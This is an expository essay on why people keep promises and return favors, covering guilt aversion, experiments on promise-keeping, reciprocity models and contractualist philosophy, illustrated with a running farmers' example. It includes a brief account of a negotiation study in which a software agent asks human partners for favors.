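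After everyone had chosen, the experimenters paid Bs for guessing how likely As had thought Bs were to roll. In all five versions of the experiment, Bs who rolled gave higher guesses than Bs who didn't. Where B could write and staying out paid $5, the averages were 73 and 45 percent. Charness and Dufwenberg took this as support for guilt aversion. Their other arguments against a fixed cost of lying were that many Bs rolled when they couldn't promise anything, and that poker players bluff without remorse because nobody expects them to tell the truth. They also noted that theories of kindness would predict the opposite effect. If A believes the promise, A expects B to get $10 instead of $14, so B has less reason to see A's trust as kind and to return it.

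The guesses are weaker evidence than they look. A B who has already decided to roll may assume that other people can foresee it. Also, Bs who promised guessed 63 percent on average and the others guessed 55, which is a small gap to explain a difference of 46 points in how often they rolled.

Part of that difference may come from the kind of person who makes promises. Ismayilov and Potters (2016), in *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?*, found that people who wrote a promise were more trustworthy even if their partner never received the message. But average cooperation did not fall when the experimenters allowed messages and ruled out promises. They concluded that cooperative people are more likely to send promises and that the promises themselves have no effect. This difference between people can't explain why Bs rolled more often overall once they could write, but any contact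 between the players might. Promises also had no effect on beliefs or behavior in Charness and Dufwenberg's 2010 experiment, where Bs could only send or withhold a ready-made one.

### Switching partners

To separate the two motives, an experimenter has to change what A expects without changing what B promised, or the other way around. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, did this with 192 students in Jena. The students exchanged short messages in pairs before they knew which of them would make the decision. The computer then picked one of them to choose between keeping €14 and rolling the die, with the same payoffs as before but in euros. In half of the pairs, it also gave the chooser a new partner from another pair. Only the chooser knew about the switch, and the chooser could read the new partner's earlier conversation.

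Suppose B has promised C to roll but is then paired with A, to whom somebody else made the same promise. A doesn't know about the switch and expects as much as C did. If B is guilt-averse, B should therefore treat A just as B would have treated C. But a preference for keeping promises gives B no reason to roll for A, because B promised A nothing.

*Promises and partner-switch* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa, 2023) later used the same switch with 226 students in Rome, but returned to the original trust game, in which B writes one message and A can't reply. The table shows what choosers did after making a promise. The beliefs are choosers' average guesses, on a scale from 0 to 1, about how confident their partner was that the chooser would roll.

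| | Original partner | New partner who had received someone else's promise | New partner who had received no promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanberg: rolled | 73% | 54% | 52% |
| Vanberg: belief | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Di Bartolomeo and colleagues: rolled | 74% | 70% | 59% |
| Di Bartolomeo and colleagues: belief | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

In Jena, choosers kept their own promises much more often than they kept other people's, although they thought both kinds of partner were about equally confident. Their behavior hardly changed when a new partner had received no promise and expected less. Vanberg concluded that people want to keep their word for its own sake. The result also fits the idea of a directed obligation, since a promise to one person gave the chooser no extra reason to be generous to another.

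The results in Rome were the opposite. Choosers treated someone else's promise almost like their own, and they rolled significantly less often for partners who had received no promise. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues see no contradiction, because the students in Jena could answer each other. Either might have to decide, so they could agree that each would roll if chosen. Vanberg may therefore have found a preference for keeping agreements, which a one-sided promise doesn't create. Reciprocity could also explain the difference. In Jena, B may have rolled because the partner would have done the same for B, but in Rome the partner had no such choice.

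Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Promises or Agreements?*, looked directly for a difference between promises and agreements. They had 192 students play Vanberg's game and sorted the conversations by who had promised what. When both had promised, choosers with their original partner rolled 59 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent when only the chooser had promised and 25 percent when nobody had. Choosers who had made an agreement but were then paired with someone who had made one with another person rolled only 40 percent of the time, which is hard to explain by expectations. The evidence on unreturned promises is weaker, because it comes from only 42 decisions and the difference between 43 and 25 percent was not statistically significant.

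In *Promises, Expectations & Causation* (2018), the same group had also repeated Vanberg's test with different chances of a switch, and their results agreed with his. So the preference for keeping one's word has held up fairly well where people can talk back and forth. For one-sided promises, the main evidence against it is the small gap between 74 and 70 percent in Rome. The same students played repeatedly there, so the statistical tests compare only eight session averages and could easily miss a modest effect.

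### Changing what the partner expects

A drawback of Vanberg's switch is that a B who meets a new partner faces expectations that somebody else created. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, wanted to change expectations while keeping the original pair together. In their experiment, 280 students in Los Angeles played a trust game in which B first sent A messages. A could then stay out, in which case each player received $2. If A stayed in, a random device determined whether B could pay A. A reliable device allowed payment five times in six, and an unreliable one once in six. Both players knew which device they had. If payment was possible, B could give A up to $12, at a cost to B of up to $4. Each B decided in advance what to give under each device if payment turned out to be possible.

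Bs who had promised to pay gave an average of $7.08 with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one, a statistically significant difference. The device made no significant difference among Bs who had not promised. Ederer and Stremitzer propose that people feel guilty about disappointing others only when their own promise supports the expectation. That would also explain why the students in Jena ignored other people's promises, although it fits less well with the students in Rome, who did not ignore them.

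Expectations mattered here, but not much. An A who trusted B completely could expect $10 from the reliable device and only $2 from the unreliable one. Yet with the unreliable device, Bs who had promised still gave more than $6 on average. Fear of disappointing A can't account for the amount above $2. Some of that amount was probably ordinary generosity, since Bs who had promised nothing gave about $4.60.

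A dislike of unequal payoffs may also explain some of what looks like guilt in games without promises. Stringhi had 128 students in Milan play a trust game in which B could share, leaving both with €8, or take €11 and leave A with nothing. In half of the sessions, all of A's payoffs were twice as large, so sharing gave A €16 and B €8. Taking the €11 now disappointed A more, so guilt-averse Bs should have shared more often. Instead, sharing fell from 44 to 20 percent, as expected if Bs disliked ending up with half as much as A. This casts doubt on reading every generous choice as an attempt to meet someone's expectations, but the experiment had no promises, so it doesn't show that guilt is irrelevant to keeping them.

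*A survey of belief-based guilt aversion in trust and dictator games* (Cartwright, 2019) is similarly cautious about the wider literature, concluding that the evidence is consistent with guilt aversion but that guilt is hard to distinguish from the effects of a norm people have internalized. The experiments as a whole suggest that both motives exist, that most people feel each to a limited degree, and that the form of the conversation affects which matters more. Krupka, Leider and Jiang (2017), cited by Di Bartolomeo and colleagues, estimated the size of the preference in a related game, where people were willing to give up about 10 percent of their total earnings to honor an informal agreement.

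### Which agreements guilt can sustain

If people dislike breaking their word, but only to a limited degree, they will keep some agreements and break others. *Promises and Conventions*, by the economist Topi Miettinen, models which ones they will keep. Two players agree on what each will do, and the agreement holds if neither player's gain from a breach would exceed their guilt. Guilt rises with the harm the breach does to the other player, and with how well the agreement treats the person who breaks it. A player feels no guilt if there was no agreement, or if the other player breaks it too. The model therefore includes no explicit beliefs. Miettinen argues that an expectation should produce guilt only if it is justified and both players share it, and that an agreement is the natural way to create such an expectation.

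Whether the best agreement holds depends on how the players' efforts combine. Suppose the farmers agree to dig a drainage ditch that serves both fields. Each hour of digging lowers the digger's payoff by 1. The first hour raises each farmer's payoff by 0.9, the second by 0.8, the third by 0.7 and the fourth by 0.6, because they start with the wettest ground. Let guilt be half the harm done.

If each farmer has agreed to dig for one hour, one who stays at home saves 1 and loses 0.8, so he gains 0.2. The other farmer also loses 0.8, which causes guilt of 0.4. This outweighs the gain, so the agreement holds. Two hours each would be better for both, with a payoff of 1 instead of 0.7, but that agreement fails because skipping the fourth hour gains 0.4 and causes only 0.3 in guilt. Economists call such efforts strategic substitutes, because the more one person does, the less the other's effort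 adds. This makes more ambitious agreements harder to keep, since a farmer who skips an hour gains more and harms the other less.

Now suppose the farmers are raising a barn, and lifting beams goes much better with two people. An hour of A's work is worth 0.6 to each of them if B works for one hour, and 0.8 if B works for two. The same applies to B's work. Their efforts are strategic complements because each makes the other more productive. If they agree to work one hour each, a farmer who stays away gains 0.4 and feels 0.3 in guilt, so the agreement fails. If they agree to two hours each, a farmer who skips an hour gains only 0.2 and feels 0.4 in guilt, so the agreement holds. The more ambitious agreement is now easier to keep. Miettinen proves that, in an important class of symmetric games with complements, if the players can sustain any agreement at all, they can sustain an efficient one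 that treats them alike.

Miettinen cites two experiments from the 1980s in support. People talked to each other and then contributed money to a common fund. When every dollar contributed was worth the same, they came close to the best possible result. When each additional dollar was worth less than the one before, talking still helped, but contributions stayed well below the efficient level.

### Explaining an obligation or recording it

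A fixed k explains little by itself, because it attributes B's repayment to a dislike of not repaying, and the evidence for that dislike is the repayment. Guilt aversion is more informative, since it ties how much B dislikes breaking a promise to something an experimenter can measure and change, and some of its predictions have failed. Vanberg's switch made the preference for keeping one's word more informative too, by testing what it predicts about how B would treat a stranger. Both theories can therefore help predict when people will keep a promise. Researchers could also fit either formula to language models, which break promises too, without assuming that the models feel anything.

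*The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2023) examines why anyone would have such a preference. It builds on the biologist Robert Trivers's suggestion that guilt evolved because it makes cheating less attractive. People who feel guilty apologize, make amends and change their behavior, so a population with guilt may do better than one without it. If that is right, it explains why people feel guilt, but whether B really owes A a day's work is a separate question.

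Vanberg points out that both sides can agree that people keep promises to avoid guilt. They disagree about whether the guilt comes from an outcome that falls short of what A predicted or from an act that violates an obligation to A. If it comes from violating an obligation, the economist has judged what B owes in some other way, and k only records that judgment.

Guilt aversion replaces the obligation with A's prediction, τ, which seems to avoid this problem, but expecting someone to do something is different from being entitled to it. *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) gives the example of a friend who always orders a beer. You would be surprised if the friend ordered something else, but you would have no complaint. A commitment creates a different kind of expectation, which lets the other party demand performance and blame someone who fails. A model that uses only τ can't distinguish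 a prediction from an entitlement. Suppose B has broken several promises before, so A helps but thinks the chance of repayment is only one half. With a θ of 0.5, B's guilt from cheating is 0.75, which is less than the 1 that cheating saves, so B stays at home. B's bad record has made the new promise easier to break, although nobody would say that B owes A any less.

Promises that nobody relies on cause a related difficulty. The dead companion on the desert island expects nothing, so guilt aversion gives the survivor no reason to keep the promise, while a fixed k gives the same reason as before the death. Sengupta and Vanberg (2022), in *Promise keeping and reliance damage*, studied a milder case, in which the promise reached someone but relying on it might not have cost her anything. Ann could trust Bob or take an outside payment of either €3 or €7, without knowing which. Bob learned the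 amount before choosing between a fair split, which gave Ann €9, and an unfair one, which gave her between €2 and €4.

When Ann would later learn the outside payment she had given up, Bobs who could send messages chose the fair split 55 percent of the time if it was €7 and 36 percent if it was €3. There was no such difference when she would never learn it, which suggests that the Bobs wanted to spare Ann regret. But promises had an effect even when the outside payment was €3 and Ann had little to regret, since on average she lost nothing by trusting a Bob who cheated. At this payment, when she would never learn the amount, 58 percent of Bobs who could send messages chose the fair split, compared with 28 percent of those who couldn't. A fixed k can explain this, but so can guilt, because an Ann who had received a promise presumably expected her €9.

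Release from a promise is harder to represent with guilt aversion. Suppose A has helped, and now tells B "never mind". If B's guilt depends on what A expected when A decided to help, as in Charness and Dufwenberg's formula, nothing A says afterwards can reduce it, so A has no power to release B. If it depends on what A expects now, the release removes B's guilt, but so does a note from B saying "I'm not coming." B could then escape any promise by giving notice of the breach. A could also stop expecting B to come without releasing B, or release B and still expect B to come out of pride. In each case, inferring from τ whether B is free gives the wrong answer.

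If the cost k is fixed, an economist can simply specify that it disappears when A releases B, as in the earlier version of the farmers' game. In Miettinen's model, a release could count as the end of the agreement, after which neither player feels guilt. The model would then need a further rule that A, but not B, can end B's obligation without the other's agreement.

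## Gratitude and the return of kindness

Suppose A brings in B's corn unasked, neither farmer mentions repayment, and B then works a day on A's field. B made no promise, so a preference for keeping promises can't explain the work. Guilt could explain it only if B thinks A was counting on a return. A simpler explanation is that A was kind and B wants to be kind back. Economists have modeled this wish mathematically, and they disagree mostly about how to measure the kindness of an action.

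### Measuring kindness

Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, judges A's kindness by comparing the payoff A gives B with the payoffs A could have given B, assuming B acts as A expects. To set the standard for comparison, Rabin excludes any option if another would make one player better off without hurting the other. B's "equitable payoff" is the midpoint between the highest and lowest payoffs B could get from the remaining options. A is kind if A gives B more than this and unkind if A gives B less.

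Rabin's players choose simultaneously. If one player in fact moves first, his definition has the same weakness as Nash equilibrium, and the second player may plan to cooperate even with someone who has just defected. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004), in *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, require each choice to be the best one at the moment the player makes it. Players start with correct beliefs, treat every past move as deliberate, and revise their view of each other's kindness as play goes on. In this "sequential reciprocity equilibrium", B maximizes

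B's payoff + Y × (B's kindness to A) × (A's kindness to B, as B sees it),

where Y is B's sensitivity to reciprocity. The product is positive when B answers kindness with kindness or unkindness with unkindness.

In the farmers' game, let p be the probability A assigned to repayment. A expected to give B 3 − p on average by helping and nothing by refusing. A's kindness is the amount by which 3 − p exceeds the midpoint of the two, which is (3 − p)/2. That is 1.5 if A expected no return and 1 if A was sure of one. B's kindness is 1.5 for repaying, which leaves A with 2, and −1.5 for staying at home, which leaves A with −1. Repaying lowers B's payoff by 1, so B repays if 3Y × (3 − p)/2 is at least 1. B always repays if Y is above 1/3 and never does if Y is below 2/9. Between those values, B repays some of the time, for example one time in three if Y is 0.25. The more A counted on repayment, the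 less kind the help was and the less reason B has to repay, which is the reverse of guilt aversion.

The same day of work can also be more or less kind depending on what else A could have done. In each row below, A works one day for B and expects nothing back.

| A's situation | Kindness of the day's work |
|---|---|
| A could have refused | 1.5 |
| A could have refused, or worked two days, worth 5 to B | 0.5 |
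| A could have refused, or burned down both farms | 1.5 |
| A's landlord ordered the work, so A had no choice | 0 |
| A could have refused, but gains from the work whatever B does | 0 |

The option of burning the farms changes nothing because wasteful options are not counted. If they were, merely leaving B alone would look generous. In the last row, refusing is the wasteful option, perhaps because birds from B's uncut field would eat A's corn. Rabin illustrates the point about forced help with a prisoner's dilemma in which one player has to cooperate. The other player then defects, since "you are not grateful to somebody who is simply doing what he must."

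### Help that pays the helper

Under Rabin's own rule, A's help is not kind if A is sure of repayment. Helping then leads to 2 for each farmer and refusing to 0 for each, so refusing is wasteful and doesn't count as an alternative when judging A's kindness. B has no kindness to return and stays at home, which contradicts A's expectation. Isoni and Sugden (2018), in *Reciprocity and the Paradox of Trust in psychological game theory*, point out that a leading theory of reciprocity therefore can't explain why people repay trust that benefits both sides. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger avoid the paradox by ignoring an option only if it is wasteful whatever the other player does. Refusing would have spared A a loss if B had not repaid, so it still counts, and A's help is kind.

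This technical difference reflects a disagreement about whether a favor done for profit is kind. Isoni and Sugden imagine a worker whose employer pays above the minimum because it predicts that grateful staff will work harder. The worker reasons that the employer acted out of self-interest, so she may do the same. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2018), in *Modelling Kindness*, reply that we don't think our friends are unkind just because they expect to gain from the friendship. They also object that under Rabin's rule a tiny change in expectations can make a kind act neutral. In the farmers' game, A's help would be kind if p were just under 1/3 but neutral at 1/3, where A expects to break even.

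Isoni and Sugden found a flaw in Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's own rule too. It could count A's trust as kind in one game and as neutral in another, even though the games differed only in that B did better by not repaying in the second. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger revised the rule to exclude an option if another is never worse for the person choosing and sometimes better. Isoni and Sugden conclude instead that people who repay trust are often playing their part in a practice that benefits everyone, on condition that others do the same, rather than returning a kindness.

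### Testing for intentions

An experimenter can separate returned kindness from general generosity by giving B the same choice when A has done nothing. *How to identify trust and reciprocity* makes this kind of comparison with three games. Isoni and Sugden cite a 2003 experiment by McCabe and colleagues, in which people were more likely to share with someone who had trusted them than in a matching game where the other person had made no choice. Vaish, Hepach and Tomasello (2018) found that three-year-olds were more generous to someone who had benefited them on purpose than to someone who had given them the same benefit unintentionally.

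Dhaene and Bouckaert (2007), in *Sequential Reciprocity in Two-Player, Two-Stage Games*, tested Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's formula directly by asking players what they believed about each other and working out what the theory predicted each would do. About 80 percent of first movers did what was best for their own earnings, what was best given a wish to reciprocate, or both. This is weak support for the theory, since purely selfish choices count as successes. Nearly all the other first movers were kinder than predicted. The behavior of second movers, who were responding to an actual kindness or unkindness, fitted the theory better.

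*A theory of reciprocity* (Falk and Fischbacher, 2006) models people who respond to the outcome of an action as well as the intention behind it.

### Kindness without a balance

Unlike chip strategies, these formulas don't show when two people are even. Suppose B has worked a day in return for A's help and can now work a second. If A expected both days, A's help still left B with a gain of 3 − 2 = 1, so its kindness was 0.5. B therefore works the second day if Y is at least 2/3, even though B has already repaid one day's help with a day's work. The formulas also leave out a kindness that wasn't returned this year if next year's harvest is a separate game.

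The formula also assigns B's repayment a kindness value of 1.5, which gives a reciprocating A a reason to repay B in turn. Many philosophers would object that people deserve gratitude only for doing more than they had to. Segal (2025) disagrees, arguing that some duties require us to show good will and that we can owe gratitude to those who fulfill them. Even so, a model should be able to distinguish a gift from a repaid debt.

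Whether gratitude is a debt depends on which of its features one takes as central. The best reason to call it a debt is that it is owed to a particular person. If A saves B's life, B can't settle the matter by being good to C, or merely by being glad to be alive. The best reason against calling it a debt is the effect of asking for payment. A loan is still owed after the lender asks for it back, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on gratitude reports an argument by the philosopher Weiss that demanding a return for a favor can cancel the gratitude owed, because the demand makes the favor look like a loan.

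If B's gratitude for A's help is a debt, a model must record A as the creditor and include a rule for when B has settled it. If it is not a debt, A's help should instead change how much B cares about A's payoff, perhaps most of all when A is in trouble. A would then have nothing to collect, and a demand from A would make B care less. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model is closer to the second view, but it cannot represent a demand that comes after the favor and changes what the favor was.

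### Equals and superiors

All these models assume that kindness calls for a return. *Expectations of Reciprocal Generosity Are Specific to Equal Relationships* (Chen and Saxe, 2026) tested this assumption in six online studies with 599 American adults. In the first three, participants read about everyday favors, such as one person buying coffee during a work meeting. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much the two people would expect the recipient to do the favor next time, and how much they would expect the same person to do it again.

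| Relationship | The other person next time | The same person again |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: not described | 4.61 | 4.75 |
| Study 1: "symmetric" | 4.75 | 4.49 |
| Study 1: "asymmetric" | 3.48 | 5.25 |
| Study 2: equal in power, status or influence | 4.98 | 4.48 |
| Study 2: unequal | 4.06 | 4.86 |
| Study 3: equals, such as cousins | 5.13 | 4.88 |
| Study 3: unequals, such as uncle and nephew | 4.67 | 5.10 |

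People expected equals to return a favor, but in a hierarchy they expected the same person to do the favor again, whether that person was the superior or the subordinate. A fourth study tested whether people were just applying customs about what bosses and employees usually do. Participants predicted who would do a favor, saw who did it, and then predicted who would do it next. Even when the giver was not the person they had predicted, they expected that person to do it again about 40 to 45 percent of the time in a hierarchy, compared with about 20 percent between equals.

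In the last two studies, participants made the choices themselves, with simulated partners and small bonuses. In the final one, receiving a favor earned 2 points and giving one earned 1, but both players got nothing if they chose the same role. After a successful first round with a partner of higher or lower rank, participants kept the same roles roughly 80 percent of the time, even when that meant giving again. With equals, they kept the same roles 53 percent of the time, so they reciprocated by switching roles only about half the time.

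Saxe suggested to MIT News that people may make the extra effort to keep track of turns when they want a relationship to stay equal. *How taking turns communicates desired equality in social relationships*, an earlier study from the same laboratory, found that people also infer equality from returned favors. Someone who repays a boss's lunch may therefore be claiming equal rank.

Both studies measured expectations, not obligations, and the 2026 study asked only Americans, and only about the next interaction. But its results are a problem for the formulas above. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger let Y vary from partner to partner, so an employee might have a Y of zero toward the boss. That would explain why the employee doesn't repay the boss for a lunch, but not why people expect the boss to provide another one.

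### Agents that ask for favors

In *An Effective Conversation Tactic for Creating Value over Repeated Negotiations*, Mell, Lucas and Gratch of the University of Southern California studied what happens when a software agent asks people for a favor. They had people negotiate with an agent five times and kept the data of the 167 who passed their checks. In the first round, the agent proposed a deal that gave it 32 points and the person 1. If the person refused, the agent got 8 and the person 2, so accepting left the person 1 point worse off and the agent 24 points better off. In the second round, some agents returned the favor with a deal that gave the person 32 points and themselves 1. Others offered the person only 4, less than the 8 available by refusing. Rounds three and four repeated the pattern.

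Half of the agents explicitly asked for a favor and added "I'll really owe you one." The rest used neutral phrases. In the fifth round, the person proposed the deal and the agent accepted any offer.

People who had granted a favor that the agent didn't return were significantly less likely to accept its next request. Mentioning favors also had a lasting benefit, whether or not the agent had repaid them. People who had heard favors mentioned reached final deals worth a total of 25.0 points out of a possible 32, compared with 22.2 for the others. But agents that had made generous offers earned more in the final round than agents that hadn't. When an agent had asked for favors without returning them, most of the extra value went to the person.

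An agent that says "I'll owe you one" has come close to making a promise, so these people were not simply returning kindness. People also rewarded the generous agents that never mentioned favors, which is better evidence of gratitude because those agents had promised nothing.

### Favors nobody asked for

A wish to return kindness gives other people a way to influence you. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger show this in the centipede game, where two players take turns either ending the game or continuing it. Continuing lowers the mover's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. If the player who moves last cares enough about returning kindness, even a selfish partner continues to the end, because the last mover must then see him as kind. Both players gain here, but a drug company that buys a doctor an expensive dinner may be relying on the same response in a way that harms patients.

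Suppose A leaves a basket of eggs on B's doorstep, which lowers A's payoff by 0.1 and raises B's by 0.5. A week later, A asks for a day's work in return, which would lower B's payoff by 1 and raise A's by 3. If B repays every favor, B loses 0.5 and A gains 2.9 each time. Mell and colleagues describe a related trick, in which a negotiator accepts a deal that suits them and claims to have done the other side a favor.

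Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's formula gives B some protection. If A was counting on the day's work, A meant to leave B worse off than with no eggs, so the gift has a kindness of −0.25 and B does not want to repay it. In equilibrium, B works for A less than half the time and on average gives up no more than the eggs were worth. But this depends on B knowing what A expected. If A convinces B that the eggs were only a present, their kindness rises to 0.25, and B does the day's work if B's Y is at least 4/3.

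Philosophers have suggested defenses that depend less on inferring A's intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, Simmons holds that B owes nothing for a benefit forced on B, and Berger that a benefactor who uses a past favor to manipulate someone through guilt may lose their claim to gratitude. B could therefore return the eggs, or keep them and ignore the hint. But B can't return a harvest that A has already brought in, and an unconscious patient can't accept or refuse a rescue. For people who are incapable of choosing, Simmons asks whether they would have wanted the benefit if they had been able to choose.

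## The contractualist view: obligations as terms people would agree to

Simmons's question about the unconscious patient is about what someone would have chosen rather than what they did choose. Contractualists apply this idea to obligations in general. They hold that B owes A a day's work if suitably placed people would agree to terms that require it.

This gives contractualists a standard that the incentive view lacked. In the yearly game, patient farmers could settle into a pattern where B repays only every second year, and nothing in the game explained what was wrong with it. A contractualist can answer that A had no reason to agree to those terms when full repayment was also possible.

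Philosophers disagree about who the imagined parties are and what they want. Thomas Hobbes and, more recently, David Gauthier start from self-interested bargainers, who accept limits on their conduct because they do better with those limits than without them. T. M. Scanlon starts from people who want to be able to justify their conduct to one another, and asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject. Some philosophers call Gauthier's kind of theory contractarianism and reserve "contractualism" for Scanlon's. The two approaches give different answers about a neighbor who is too ill ever to work. On the first, self-interested farmers owe this neighbor nothing, because they gain nothing by including the neighbor in a deal. On Scanlon's, the neighbor could object to a principle that allowed the others to ignore the sick, and the objection would count however little the neighbor had to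 offer.

### What nobody could reasonably reject

Suppose B deliberately leads A to expect that B will do a day's work. B knows that A wants to be sure of it and speaks in order to assure A, and both of them know all this. The principle of fidelity that Scanlon defends in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) then requires B to do the work, unless A consents to B's not doing it or B has a special justification.

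Scanlon tests a principle by comparing people's possible objections to it with their possible objections to the alternatives. B could object that a day's work is a burden, but B could have avoided it by saying nothing, or by telling A not to count on it. A weaker principle would let B withdraw by giving notice or paying for A's loss. A could object that a promise of that kind would not assure A that the work would be done, which is what A wanted. A's objection is stronger, so B can't reasonably reject the stricter principle.

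The principle covers several features that the payoff formulas left out. A can release B, a broken leg can count as a special justification, and B can't escape the obligation just by sending a note saying "I'm not coming." The principle also applies without a court or custom. Scanlon imagines two strangers on opposite banks of a river, each holding a weapon that the other has lost. One leads the other to expect an exchange, gets his own weapon thrown back, and walks off with both. The strangers share no practice of promising, but Scanlon thinks the one who walks off has done the same kind of wrong as a promise-breaker.

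Still, the obligation depends on B having given A some assurance, and the philosophers Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace argued in 2003 that this makes the account circular. A can be confident that B will do the work only if A thinks B has a reason to do it. If that reason is the principle of fidelity, the principle must already apply, yet it applies only once A is confident. The same problem arose with the guilt-averse farmers, in the equilibrium where A expects nothing and B therefore feels no guilt. Kolodny and Wallace solved it by bringing back a social practice of promising, which gives B a reason to perform before A has any confidence. A related problem arises when B has a bad record and A doesn't believe the promise at all. B has then given A no assurance, and the principle seems not to apply.

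### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

Scanlon's argument persuades B only if B cares about being able to justify staying at home. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier tried to persuade Hobbes's Foole, who cares only about his own payoff. A "straightforward maximizer" chooses whatever gives him the highest payoff at each point. A "constrained maximizer" keeps fair agreements with people who seem disposed to keep them too, and treats everyone else as a straightforward maximizer would.

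Take the version of the farmers' game in which both decide at the same time. Farmers meet at random, and a share r of them are constrained. Two constrained farmers recognize each other with probability p and then help each other, so each gets 2. Otherwise both stay at home and get 0. A constrained farmer who meets a straightforward one is taken in with probability q, and helps for nothing, ending at −1 while the other gets 3. The average payoffs are

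constrained: 2rp − (1 − r)q

straightforward: 3rq.

Constraint pays when the upper figure exceeds the lower one. Collecting the terms in q gives 2rp > (1 + 2r)q, and dividing by 2rq gives

p/q > 1 + 1/(2r).

| Share of farmers who are constrained | How many times larger than q must p be? |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 51 |
| 1 in 10 | 6 |
| 1 in 2 | 2 |
| 9 in 10 | 1.56 |

If half the farmers are constrained, and p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, a constrained farmer averages 0.7 and a straightforward one 0.3. At these values of p and q, constrained farmers do better than straightforward ones whenever more than one farmer in six is constrained. But straightforward farmers benefit from learning to look honest. If they raise q to 0.5, constrained farmers do better only when more than five in six are constrained, and if nobody can tell the two kinds apart, they never do better. Gauthier thought people were "translucent",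 meaning that others can judge their dispositions more accurately than by guessing, but not with certainty. Programs that read each other's code, as in program equilibrium, could bring q close to zero.

In Hume's version, A decides before B, so B can't be exploited. A constrained B gets help with probability p and then ends with 2, while a straightforward B gets help with probability q and then ends with 3. A constrained B therefore does better on average if p/q is above 3/2, whatever the rest of the district is like.

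B's gain depends on what A can see of B's character today, not on future harvests, so a constrained B repays even when about to leave the district for good.

### A rational disposition and an irrational act

Once A has brought in the corn, though, B's disposition has already secured A's help, and B would now do better by staying at home. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it can be rational to make yourself disposed to act irrationally, and that the resulting acts are still irrational. He described a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily crazy, so that a robber's threats stop working on him. It is rational for the man to take the drug, even though he acts irrationally under its influence.

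Gauthier replied that we should judge a choice by the disposition behind it. If constrained farmers do better than others, their disposition is the rational one, and repaying A is rational because it expresses that disposition. Critics answered that this assumes what is in dispute. Gauthier's argument also seems to justify carrying out terrible threats, since a disposition to do so might benefit people on average too, yet few people think it rational to carry out a threat that has already failed.

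Gauthier later narrowed the claim in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), where he argued that carrying out a plan is rational only as long as it leaves you better off than if you had never adopted it. Repaying passes this test, since it leaves B with 2 and B would have had 0 without the promise. The incumbent's threat to fight any entrant fails, because fighting now brings 0, and an incumbent who had never made the threat would have given way and received 1.

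The revised test departs sharply from backward induction, because it compares keeping the promise with never having made it, which is no longer an option for B. But it also releases B fairly easily. Suppose the stranger offers B other work on the same day for a net gain of 2.5. If B had never promised, B would have lost the corn but been free to take the work, ending with 2.5. Keeping the promise brings only 2, so Gauthier's test no longer supports it. On Raz's account, B should not weigh the stranger's offer at all.

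### Bargaining in the imagination

Constrained maximizers keep only fair agreements, so they need to know which terms are fair. Gauthier had his own formula, but economists more often use one that John Nash proposed in 1950. The Nash bargaining solution multiplies the parties' gains over having no deal together and selects the terms with the highest product. For the farmers, full repayment gives a product of 2 × 2 = 4, while repayment every second year gives 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25, so they would reject repayment every second year.

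The deal with the highest product doesn't always have the highest total. Levine, Chater and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-rational contractualism*, give the example of ten tokens, each worth $1 to one person and $2 to another. Giving all ten to the second person produces the highest total, $20, but the first would never agree to it. The Nash solution gives them five each, for a total of $15. The Nash solution also rewards bargaining power. If B's cousin would help B even if A didn't, leaving B with 1, B needs A less. In a deal that allows payments in grain, A would then have to give B half a unit, leaving A with 1.5 and B with 2.5.

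Levine and colleagues use this idea to explain how people make moral judgments. They propose that the ideal judgment is the one the affected people would reach by negotiating. Since nobody has time to negotiate everything, people use shortcuts that save effort but lose some accuracy, which is what "resource-rational" means. The shortcuts can simplify the negotiation, the issue being negotiated, or both. If B wants to repay A a day late, the possibilities might look like this.

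| | Actually talk | Imagine the talk | Reuse an old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| This one case | Ask A | Would A agree to wait a day? | A didn't mind last year |
| How much each person's interests count | Discuss whether B takes A for granted | Would A feel undervalued? | Give A's needs their usual weight |
| A general rule | Hold a village meeting | What if everyone repaid late? | "Repay on the agreed day" |

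Virtual bargaining means imagining how people would negotiate a single case. It can be used to choose between equilibria when Nash's equilibrium concept can't. Suppose two players get 10 and 9 if both go left, 1 and 11 if both go right, and nothing if they fail to match. Both matches are equilibria, but the player who would get only 1 would never agree to go right, so both can work out that they should go left. Asking "what if everyone did that?" is called universalization, and it works better for rules that affect many people. In the last column, a rule is a stored result of earlier bargaining, real or imagined. It takes little effort to apply, but people should reconsider it when the case is unusual or the stakes are high.

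Virtual bargaining could fill the gap in the farmers' contract, which set no price for the second day's work that A's field needed after the storm. If the farmers had discussed storms before the harvest, an even split of the gains in a storm year would have given each of them 1.5, and A would have paid 0.5 for the second day. But B could also imagine them bargaining after the storm, when the second day is worth 3 to A and costs B 1. An even split of that gain of 2 sets the price at 2. Both prices come from fair bargaining between the same two people, so the theory also needs a rule for when the imagined conversation takes place. The earlier date looks more reasonable here, because the later one lets B profit from A's bad luck.

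### A million dollars to paint a house blue

*When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested virtual bargaining with cases so odd that people were unlikely to have a ready answer. In one study, a stranger offers a man called Hank $1 million to pick a name from the phone book and paint that person's house blue. Hank picks Steve but can't reach him before deciding. Hank has also read about Carol, whose house somebody repainted by accident. The researchers asked 163 people what the most morally acceptable thing for Hank to do was.

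| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Accept and give some of the money to Steve | 42.3% |
| Refuse | 41.7% |
| Accept and give some to both Steve and Carol | 10.4% |
| Accept and keep all the money | 3.7% |
| Accept and give the money to charity | 1.8% |
| Accept and give some to Carol only | 0% |

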